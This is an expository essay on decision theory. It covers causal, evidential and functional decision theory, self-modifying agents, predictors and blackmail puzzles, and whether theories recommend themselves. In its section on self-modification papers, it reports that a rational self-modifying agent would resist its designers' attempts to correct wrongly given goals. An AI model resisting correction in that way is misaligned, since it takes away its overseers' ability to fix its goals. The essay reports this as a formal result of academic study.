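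### A predictor who rewards two-boxers

Son-of-CDT won't necessarily take one box, even against predictors who read it after t₀. In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has predicted what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to take one box there, and puts in $1 million if she expects it to take both. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, but agents disposed to take one box in the ordinary game get $1,000, while those disposed to take both get $1,001,000.

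With perfect predictors, a one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge game. A CDT agent writing a successor that might face either would make it a one-boxer only if Newcomb's problem were at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think so. One of his readers objected that people constantly judge each other's trustworthiness and reward it, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The objection is plausible, but Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and their reputations. A hitchhiker who would hate to cheat her rescuer may pay him under CDT, without changing her decision rule.

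### Blackmail with the old code

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show how much the date of the rewrite can matter. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict it perfectly. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

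Once the virus is out, a CDT program pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program could rewrite itself before he took its code, it would follow CDT and make itself refuse to pay, and he would then not release the virus.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has only the program's original code. The program can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account. If the program would make itself refuse, he could work that out from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT program treats his forecast as fixed. If it assigns probability v to the release, its expected loss is $100 million × v if it remains a payer and $150 million × v if it becomes a refuser. It therefore remains a payer. The researcher foresees this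 and releases the virus, and the program loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that a program certain to face the virus would pay $49 million to stop anyone from making it a refuser.

Rewriting itself sooner would not help the program, because its original code existed from its first moment and it can never influence a forecast made from that code. The original code has the same role as the DNA in the version with a forecast from birth. A causalist programmer could avoid the trouble by writing a program that refuses from the start, since that choice causally affects the original code. But if the researcher had based his forecast on a study of the programmer, the programmer would face the same problem.

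*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* discusses a possible escape, that the agent may itself be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the trading program thinks it has probability s of being a simulation, cares about the real program's money, and is certain to face the virus if it is real. Becoming a refuser saves $100 million if it is the simulation and loses $50 million if it is real, so it should rewrite itself if s is above 1/3. This argument works if the researcher runs the code. If he only reads it, it is not obvious that the program can reasonably think it might be part of his forecast, though the paper raises that possibility.

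### What later successors inherit

Suppose a CDT agent writes Son-of-CDT at 7:00, a predictor reads Son-of-CDT at 8:00, and Son-of-CDT writes its own successor at 9:00. If that successor plays Newcomb's problem against this predictor, whose forecast is based on the 8:00 reading, it takes one box, because what the original agent wrote at 7:00 could still affect the forecast. According to Arbital, every later successor also uses 7:00 as the cutoff, rather than the time of its own creation. Against a predictor who read the original agent at 6:00, every generation takes both boxes.

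Son-of-CDT has no reason to change the date, because by its own standards a successor that started again from 9:00 would take both boxes against the 8:00 predictor and get $11,000 instead of about $990,000. The original agent, however, has a strong reason to act early. If it had waited until 9:00 to write Son-of-CDT, the 8:00 predictor would have read a CDT agent, and the successor would have taken both boxes.

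The successors also inherit the original agent's weakness against anyone who studied it before 7:00. Suppose a rival read the agent's code at 6:00 and then committed to rejecting any split of $10 that gives the rival less than $9.99, whether the offer comes from the agent or from anything the agent builds. The agent takes the rival's policy as given and prefers a cent to nothing, so it writes a successor that offers $9.99. The rival's plan works only if it can recognise the successor, and CDT would recommend hiding the successor's origin because doing so can affect how the rival treats it.

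### Self-modification without predictors

Without predictors, an agent has much less reason to change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that can replace its own program at every step. Each of its choices has two parts, an act w in the world and the program π′ that will make the next choice. They call an agent realistic if it predicts what the new program will do and judges the results by its present goals. After history h, it values a choice at

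Q(h, w, π′) = Σₑ P(e given h, w) × [u(e) + γ × V(π′, h, w, e)]

Here e is what the agent observes next, u(e) is the utility of the history up to that point, V is the value of letting π′ run from then on, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later utility.

They prove that if a realistic agent's first program is optimal, every program it later switches to also acts optimally by the original standards, in the situations the agent actually reaches. Suppose the agent considered installing a program that would choose badly after some observation. It could instead perform the same act in the world and keep its first program. Every observation would be just as likely, and the agent would do better after at least one of them, so installing the worse program can't have been optimal.

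The successor an agent would build depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a command that resets its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will then have would use the command. An agent that ignores how modifications affect its later choices would be indifferent to the command and might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent, which accounts for those effects and judges them by its current goals, would leave the command alone because its altered self would no longer try to win. For the same reason, it would resist if its designers had given it the wrong goals and tried to correct them.

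Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee weakens for agents that optimise imperfectly. Let the agent's first choice fall short of the best available by at most ε, and let each step yield a utility between 0 and 1. The expected loss from step t onwards, compared with keeping the first program, can be as large as

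min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) as much at the start, so installing a program that will do very badly later can count as a small mistake now. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the most the agent can lose is 10. The worst-case bound on its loss rises to about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66, though many agents would do better. Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly mistaken beliefs or goals do not deteriorate in this way.

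Both papers assume that the agent's observations do not depend on which program it has installed. In the formula, the probability of e depends on h and w but not on π′. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. A predictor who reads the code breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent waits while she examines its code and then takes one box. It will find the million with probability 0.99 if she read a one-boxing program, but with probability 0.01 if she read a two-boxing program that took one box by mistake. The acts in the world are the same in both cases, so the probability of the observation depends on the installed program, and the proof fails.

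Predictors can also give the agent a reason to change its successor's goals. Everitt and colleagues note that, for any policy in a setting without self-modification, some utility function makes the policy optimal by rewarding exactly the acts it prescribes. An agent that wanted a one-boxing successor could therefore build one that still uses CDT but strongly dislikes taking the second box.

### Should a theory recommend itself?

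Yudkowsky and Soares use these results as an objection to CDT. They expect a correct decision theory to "endorse its own use", but under CDT, agents should stop using it for future Newcomb-like problems and keep using it for those already under way. They credit CDT only with being able to identify its own flaws. They add that anyone would be glad if a beloved daughter followed the theory that gets people more of what they want, and that it would be strange to hide the correct theory from her for her own good.

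By their account, Simon Burgess in a 2004 paper and James Joyce in a 2015 conversation accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. Burgess's point about intentions supports this position. A disposition to take one box can cause a predictor to supply the million, but taking one box later can't. CDT evaluates both the disposition and the act by their effects, and it reaches different verdicts because those effects differ. Likewise, a person can want to be someone who will drink the toxin without thinking that drinking it is a good idea.

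Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. A causalist can reject this step because making the commitment causes the benefit, while behaving afterwards as if one had made it causes only the loss of $1,000. This is the same disagreement as the one over Newcomb's problem.

EDT doesn't recommend itself in every case either. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly, demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. If an evidential program receives the demand, it pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Programs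 that would pay lose $100.2 million on average, while those that would refuse lose $0.6 million. Before any demand arrives, an evidential program would therefore bind itself to refuse if it could.

Self-recommendation is also a doubtful test of a decision rule, because Son-of-CDT passes it. An agent using Son-of-CDT would keep the rule and build successors that use it, yet it would still lose to anyone who examined the original agent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this test alone. They say their other arguments get their force from the one about how much agents actually receive.

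Failing the test may not show that a rule is bad, since a predictor could reward or punish any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards only agents that always choose the alphabetically first option. They consider such problems unfair because the reward depends on how an agent decides, and consider Newcomb's problem fair because the reward depends on a predicted act. Schwarz thinks Newcomb's Revenge is no less fair than Newcomb's problem. It also rewards a predicted act, although the act belongs to a different problem, so ruling it out as unfair would require a narrower account of fairness.

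Someone who accepts CDT's advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to reject its advice in Retro Blackmail, where the agent is choosing whether to rewrite itself and again cannot affect the prediction. Causalists often offer the consolation that a rational agent would have made itself a one-boxer before the prediction. That consolation is unavailable in Retro Blackmail, because the predictor works from the program's original code and the program never had a chance to rewrite itself first.

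## Can the theory be changed so that later selves keep to the plan?

CDT tells an agent to decide afresh at every choice point, so the agent departs from plans it would have paid to bind itself to. Several philosophers have proposed rules under which a later self follows the plan without being bound by a contract or rewritten. Any such rule must specify what time the plan dates from and whose choices it includes.

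### Policy-CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a rule they call policy-CDT. The agent works out which plan CDT would have recommended committing to before its first choice, then follows that plan even though it never made the commitment. The buyer who can pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale has four plans: pay, refuse and buy B1, refuse and buy B2, or refuse and buy nothing. Whatever the seller forecast, refusing and buying nothing leaves him $0.20 better off than paying, so he never pays and avoids the certain loss.

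He still buys a box, though. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so on Monday at least one plan that includes a purchase looks worth $0.50 or more. He carries out that plan and loses $0.25 on average, more than the $0.20 that standard CDT would have cost him. His two selves now agree, but on Tuesday's valuation of the boxes.

A further problem is that policy-CDT's verdict depends on when the plan is made. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent's first choice comes before the scan, when the best commitment is to take one box, so policy-CDT requires it to take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, its first choice would come after the scan, and policy-CDT would require it to take both. Causalists won't want a decision about a peppermint to make this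 difference, especially if on Thursday the agent thought it very unlikely that it would ever meet a predictor. Policy-CDT violates what the philosopher Edward McClennen called separability, roughly the condition that the right act at a choice point depends only on what lies ahead.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's choice. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If the husband's plan covers only his own acts, it begins on Tuesday, so he will buy a box and his wife will pay $0.20 to stop him. If the plan covers both spouses, the theory needs a test for when two people's choices form a single plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know how policy-CDT should handle this case. An agent that builds a successor raises the same question, because the successor's first choice comes after its builder's.

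### Cohesive decision theory

The peppermint would stop mattering if every plan dated from the same moment, whatever choices the agent had faced since. Meacham describes a rule of this kind, cohesive decision theory. It ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, given its beliefs, desires and options at the time. Let P₀ and V₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and values, and let w range over possible worlds. A strategy S is worth

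U(S) = Σ_w P₀(w supposing S) × V₀(w)

The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. Reading "supposing" causally gives a causal version of the theory, and conditioning on S gives an evidential one. Learning can change which act the agent performs, because a strategy can assign different acts to different beliefs, but it doesn't change the ranking of strategies.

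Meacham tests standard CDT on a longer version of Death in Damascus. The man starts halfway between the two cities and chooses his direction at every step. Either city is an hour away, and he wants to arrive soon. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He paces for four hours before the jackals force him to choose. Under the cohesive rule, he ranks whole routes by the beliefs he had before his first step. If he thought the two cities equally dangerous at that point, walking straight to either one ranks above pacing.

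Defenders of CDT could answer that a man able to bind himself wouldn't have paced either. Meacham replies that such a man has extra options and so faces a different problem. A theory's better advice in one situation doesn't justify its worse advice in another when a rival rule does well in both.

The cohesive rule has the same limits as a commitment made when the agent first exists. An agent following the causal version of the rule takes one box if the predictor examined the agent after it came into existence, but takes both if she made her forecast before then. The trading program in Retro Blackmail would still pay the blackmailer.

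It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Meacham suggests the first probabilities the agent ever had, the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal observer in its situation. Some people object that an agent should act on its current beliefs rather than old ones. Meacham answers that this begs the question, since an agent that now believes cohesive decision theory is correct will be doing what it now thinks reasonable.

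A more practical problem arises when the agent may fail to follow the rule. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. Similarly, if January counts as the starting point, the theory implies that the worker with the December bonus should opt for cash and save it, even if she has only a 10% chance of saving it. Opting for cash is then worth 3.7 to her, compared with 8 for the pension.

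Meacham also gives a version that keeps the agent's initial probabilities but uses its current values. This protects the plan against changes in what the agent knows, but not in what it wants. It would not help the worker in December either, because by then she prefers to spend.

### Valuing later acts like present ones

*A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) suggests a smaller repair for Spencer's two-room problem. The agent refuses to enter the room with the $40 envelope because it foresees taking an almost certainly empty box there, although once inside it would value that box at $50 or more. Rothfus attributes the problem to this difference in how causalists value present and future acts. His version of CDT values both in the same way, and it satisfies Spencer's principle about guaranteed amounts in this problem.

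The improvement may not make the agent richer. If it values its later choice of a box the way it would value a present one, it enters the second room expecting at least $50. Unless something else changes its mind inside, it then takes a box and usually finds it empty, while the standard CDT agent collects $35 in the other room. Rothfus also shows that valuing present and future acts the same way isn't enough to satisfy Spencer's principle in every problem.

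### Resolute choice

The hitchhiker in the desert would pay up to $979,010 for a device that made her hand over $1,000 in the city. A resolute hitchhiker doesn't need the device, because she plans to pay, the driver sees that she means it, and she pays. This is the practical case for resolute choice, which McClennen developed in 1990. It gives an agent the benefits of binding herself without the expense, even where nobody sells binding contracts. David Gauthier likewise argued that in problems like Newcomb's an agent should evaluate plans rather than single decisions.

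Accounts of resoluteness vary, and Kollin, in an online discussion of McClennen's book, finds the book somewhat unclear on the point. Sometimes being resolute seems to mean being able to make commitments in one's own mind, and at other times it seems to mean being sensitive in a certain way to how one reached the present choice. The difference matters for someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the forecast. She has made no commitment, so she has nothing to keep to. But if being resolute means following the plan that would have been best at the outset, she should take one box anyway. On that reading, resolute choice is close to policy-CDT, and its defenders need an answer to the peppermint case.

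On the other reading, resolute choice gives up separability in a more familiar way. Two travellers at the same cash machine may have the same beliefs and desires, although only one of them resolved to pay a driver. Under CDT, both should do the same thing. Most people would say that the traveller who made the promise has a reason to pay that the other lacks. A causalist can agree, but will attribute that reason to the traveller's desire not to break her word. The test case is therefore a hitchhiker who doesn't care about her word at all. Defenders of resolute choice have to say that a plan binds her simply because she adopted it and it has served her well, which causalists deny.

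### Decisions that cause predictions

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causalists should take one box for causal reasons. He had favored taking both boxes since 1976. He now distinguishes the act of taking a box from the decision to take it, where the decision is the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. In the usual causal diagram, the act and the forecast each influence the money, and neither influences the other. Spohn adds the decision as a separate variable, with an arrow to the act and, if the predictor detects the decision itself, another to the forecast.

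CDT then applies to the decision in the ordinary way. With a 90% reliable predictor, deciding to take one box is worth $900,000 and deciding to take both is worth $101,000, because the decision causes the forecast. This requires no backward causation. Spohn calls the extended diagrams reflexive because they include the agent's own decision among the causes.

The idea works best in the toxin puzzle. In Spohn's version, a brain scanner checks at midnight whether the agent intends to drink the toxin at noon, and the prize for intending to is $10,000. An agent that leaves the decision until noon will refuse to drink, and the scanner will find no intention. An agent that decides before midnight to drink causes both the prize and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. Spohn builds resoluteness into the meaning of a decision. For him, being decided includes refusing to reconsider,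 so his agent drinks at noon without further thought.

His theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, the agent may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, the agent is better off without the desire, and so without smoking. In Ellery Eells's diagram of Newcomb's problem, as in the gene case, an earlier factor causes both the forecast and the decision. Spohn agrees that taking both boxes is then rational. His verdict therefore depends on whether the predictor reads the agent's decision or something that came before it, such as the agent's DNA.

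Newcomb's problem fits Spohn's diagram less well than the toxin puzzle does, because the agent seems to decide while standing in front of the boxes. Spohn answers that deliberating may reveal a commitment the agent had all along, just as most people have long believed that no polar bears live in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Someone committed all along to taking both boxes would fit the diagram equally well, and by the time she reflects on her commitment, she can't change what the predictor saw.

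In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) defend a similar common-cause argument without a hidden early decision. They treat a decision as an extended process, like a golf swing that needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. A rational person's states of mind have to cohere over time, and they argue that this coherence links her choice to the predictor's forecast. A two-boxer can accept the link and still say that only the part of the process before the forecast affected the money.

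### Functional decision theory

The main rival from outside CDT drops the question of when the agent made its decision. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into acts. It asks which output would have the best results:

U(a) = E[V given do(the function's output is a)]

When a CDT agent evaluates an option, it imagines changing a single act and its effects. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed or accurately modelled, along with everything that depends on the output, and holds the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence subjunctive, and compare it to two calculators both adding 6288 and 1048. If the correct sum were different, both displays would be different, though no signal passes between them. But if both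 calculators were pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. A predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function as the displays depend on the sum, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem because its decision doesn't affect whether it has the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, just as painting one calculator doesn't affect the other's colour.

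In Retro Blackmail, an agent that follows FDT refuses to pay. The researcher worked from the program's original code, but his conclusion depends on what that code computes, so supposing that the program refuses means supposing that he never releases the virus. Neither the date of the forecast nor the peppermint changes this. FDT also avoids the married couple's problem, because the husband would buy neither box on Tuesday. His wife can work this out, so she keeps her $0.20.

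An FDT agent also pays the driver after reaching the city, and it takes one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem even when it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge these two cases differently only because of how the stories are told. The first has a person dying in the desert and a debt of gratitude, and the second has $1,000 in a box.

A drawback of this change is that the agent must suppose something impossible. If its function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 and 1048 make 7336, yet the agent must ask what would happen if the function returned "both". Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask "What if I used a different function?" But the predictor studied the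 function the agent actually has. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicted its real function predicted the substitute's behaviour, which brings back the impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz groups FDT with cohesive decision theory and Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory. All three judge an act by how well agents disposed to perform it do. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report he later published, Schwarz argues that FDT's advice can be "insane". Suppose a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on anyone's future behaviour. Under FDT, he should refuse, because blackmailers avoid people who refuse. Schwarz objects that the blackmail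 has already happened, so the man can no longer avoid it.

The example works only if the blackmailer almost never misjudges people. Suppose she demands $1, ruin costs $1,000,000, and she approaches only people she expects to pay, with a probability ε of misjudging anyone. People who would refuse lose 1,000,000ε dollars on average, and people who would pay lose 1 − ε. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if ε is below about one in a million, and otherwise recommends paying. Schwarz does stipulate that she is extremely reliable. So in the cases where FDT gives the advice he finds insane, almost nobody who would follow it receives the demand, though the rare person who does still loses $1,000,000 by refusing.

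Schwarz's other example is harder for FDT. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having a child, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends having the child, while a man who follows CDT stays childless and has a better life. A defender can compare the man who follows FDT to the hitchhiker who pays after he has been rescued. But the argument that FDT agents do better on average then depends on counting people who were never born among those who do worse, and Schwarz sees no meaningful sense in which FDT does better here.

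Schwarz also doubts, more generally, that "doing better" favours either theory without further assumptions. Among people who face a given blackmail demand, those who pay do better, but over a whole life, people known to refuse may do better because they face fewer demands. Schwarz thinks it is fairer to compare how the theories do in the same decision problems, however those problems came about, though he admits he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

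The technical objections are the stronger part of Schwarz's report. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both" implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it is full. An agent that blocks these inferences while remaining certain of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because some of its certainties entail that its supposition is false. Joyce's representation theorem assumes coherence, so Schwarz doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it carries over to FDT. He also asks whether supposing a different answer to one problem leaves FDT's answers to other problems unchanged. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of choosing a different act in another kind of problem.

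Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this." This supposition is possible because such agents could exist, even if they don't use FDT. The agent would still need a way to work out which predictors and copies would have behaved differently if it had been that kind of agent.

### How precise is it now?

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to specify what an agent should do when it supposes a different output. It draws a causal graph whose variables include mathematical facts, such as "my algorithm pays the driver". In this graph, an agent can observe the effects of an act it has yet to choose, which never happens in an ordinary causal graph. The hitchhiker, for example, sees that she is in the city, and her being there depends on whether her algorithm pays. The post therefore separates cutting the links into the output from forgetting whatever depends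 on it, a distinction CDT never needs.

| | Keep all observations | Forget what depends on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the output | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| Leave those links | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays the driver |

If rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1, a hitchhiker who forgets that she is already safe compares 999 with 0 and pays, whether or not she also cuts the links. Cutting the links does matter in another case, where an agent has proved that it will either burn $10 or die soon, but not both. Burning money has no effect on its health. An agent that only forgets burns the $10, while one that also cuts the links keeps it. The post doesn't settle which rule is better.

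It also does not say how to draw the graph. Probabilities give evidence about an ordinary causal graph, because the graph implies that some variables are independent once the values of others are known. The post suggests that the same kind of evidence might be found for mathematical facts, but an agent that already knows the facts gives them probabilities near 0 or 1, which removes the evidence. The agent could use an earlier state of its beliefs, perhaps from an earlier step of a logical inductor, or it could count two facts as connected when their shortest proofs share material. A reader pointed out that shared material can reveal only facts that support each other, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

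The best formulation in the post starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against these patterns and revises it. According to the post, a proper formal theory would have to eliminate the guess. Under this formulation, the agent must also never update its probabilities on what it observes. Otherwise it could count its copies twice, once as evidence about which world it is in and again as beneficiaries of its choice. An agent that never updates has to judge its options by its starting beliefs, which brings back Meacham's question of which beliefs those are. The operation is now fairly well defined once a graph is given, but there is still no formal account of where the graph comes from, which is the hardest part of Schwarz's complaint.

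### Do evidential agents keep to their plans?

An agent that follows EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and declines both boxes in the Adversarial Offer, without any change to the theory. But it doesn't always keep to its plans. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, it would commit beforehand to leaving the $1,000, but it takes both boxes once it sees what's in them. With a 99% reliable predictor, it can expect $11,000. If it could wear a blindfold, and the predictor forecast what it would do blindfolded, it would take one box and expect $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to see the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since a rational agent shouldn't expect free and accurate information to leave it worse off.

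Evidential agents don't reliably end up richer either. They do worse than causal agents in the series of baseball bets, in Evidential Blackmail and in Weatherson's problem with several choices. These cases weaken the argument that one-boxers' wealth is a sign of their rationality, though they don't make CDT the better theory.

A more basic difficulty is how an evidential agent should value a plan. EDT assigns values to propositions, so a plan such as "if the news is good, do this, and if it is bad, do that" must first be expressed as a proposition. *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus, 2021) shows that the agent's consistency depends on the meaning of "if" in the plan.

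Suppose an agent will soon learn whether an investment has paid $10 or nothing, and can then collect an extra $1 by filling in a form. It thinks it is more likely to bother with the form after bad news:

| | Collects the $1 | Doesn't collect |
|---|---|---|
| Investment failed | 40% | 10% |
| Investment succeeded | 10% | 40% |

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B". On that reading, "collect whatever the news" means only that the agent ends up in the left-hand column. Learning this would suggest that the investment failed, so the plan is worth (0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 11) / 0.5, or $3. "Never collect" is worth (0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5, or $8. The agent therefore prefers never collecting, but then collects the dollar whatever news it hears.

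Huttegger and Rothfus avoid this by using Richard Bradley's account of indicative conditionals, in which we suppose that something is in fact the case. They need two conditions. The first is that "if A, then B" is at least as good as "if A, then C" exactly when "A and B" is at least as good as "A and C". The second is that, when the possible pieces of news exclude each other and cover every case, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its conditionals. If a plan prescribed an inferior act after some piece of news, replacing that act with a better one would raise one term of the sum and leave the others unchanged. The best plan therefore never prescribes an inferior act. In the example, collecting is better after either piece of news, so the agent plans to collect and does.

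This makes an evidential agent dynamically consistent, but the agent still does poorly with the transparent boxes. Taking both boxes is better whether or not the agent sees the million, and by the same two conditions it is also the best plan beforehand. The agent keeps to its plan and can expect only $11,000. It would still pay for a contract that bound it to take one box, because signing is a separate act and very good news. The agent is consistent because the planner accepts the later self's preferences, as in the sequential version of CDT that Everitt and colleagues proposed.

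Rothfus's *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* extends the charge of dynamic inconsistency from CDT and EDT to every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates, given the critics' assumptions about what agents believe. A theorist can therefore reject one of the postulates, reject the assumptions about belief, or accept that rational agents are sometimes inconsistent. If resolute choice or FDT does keep agents to their plans under those assumptions, it must violate at least one of the postulates, and its defenders need to explain why that postulate is less attractive than it looks.
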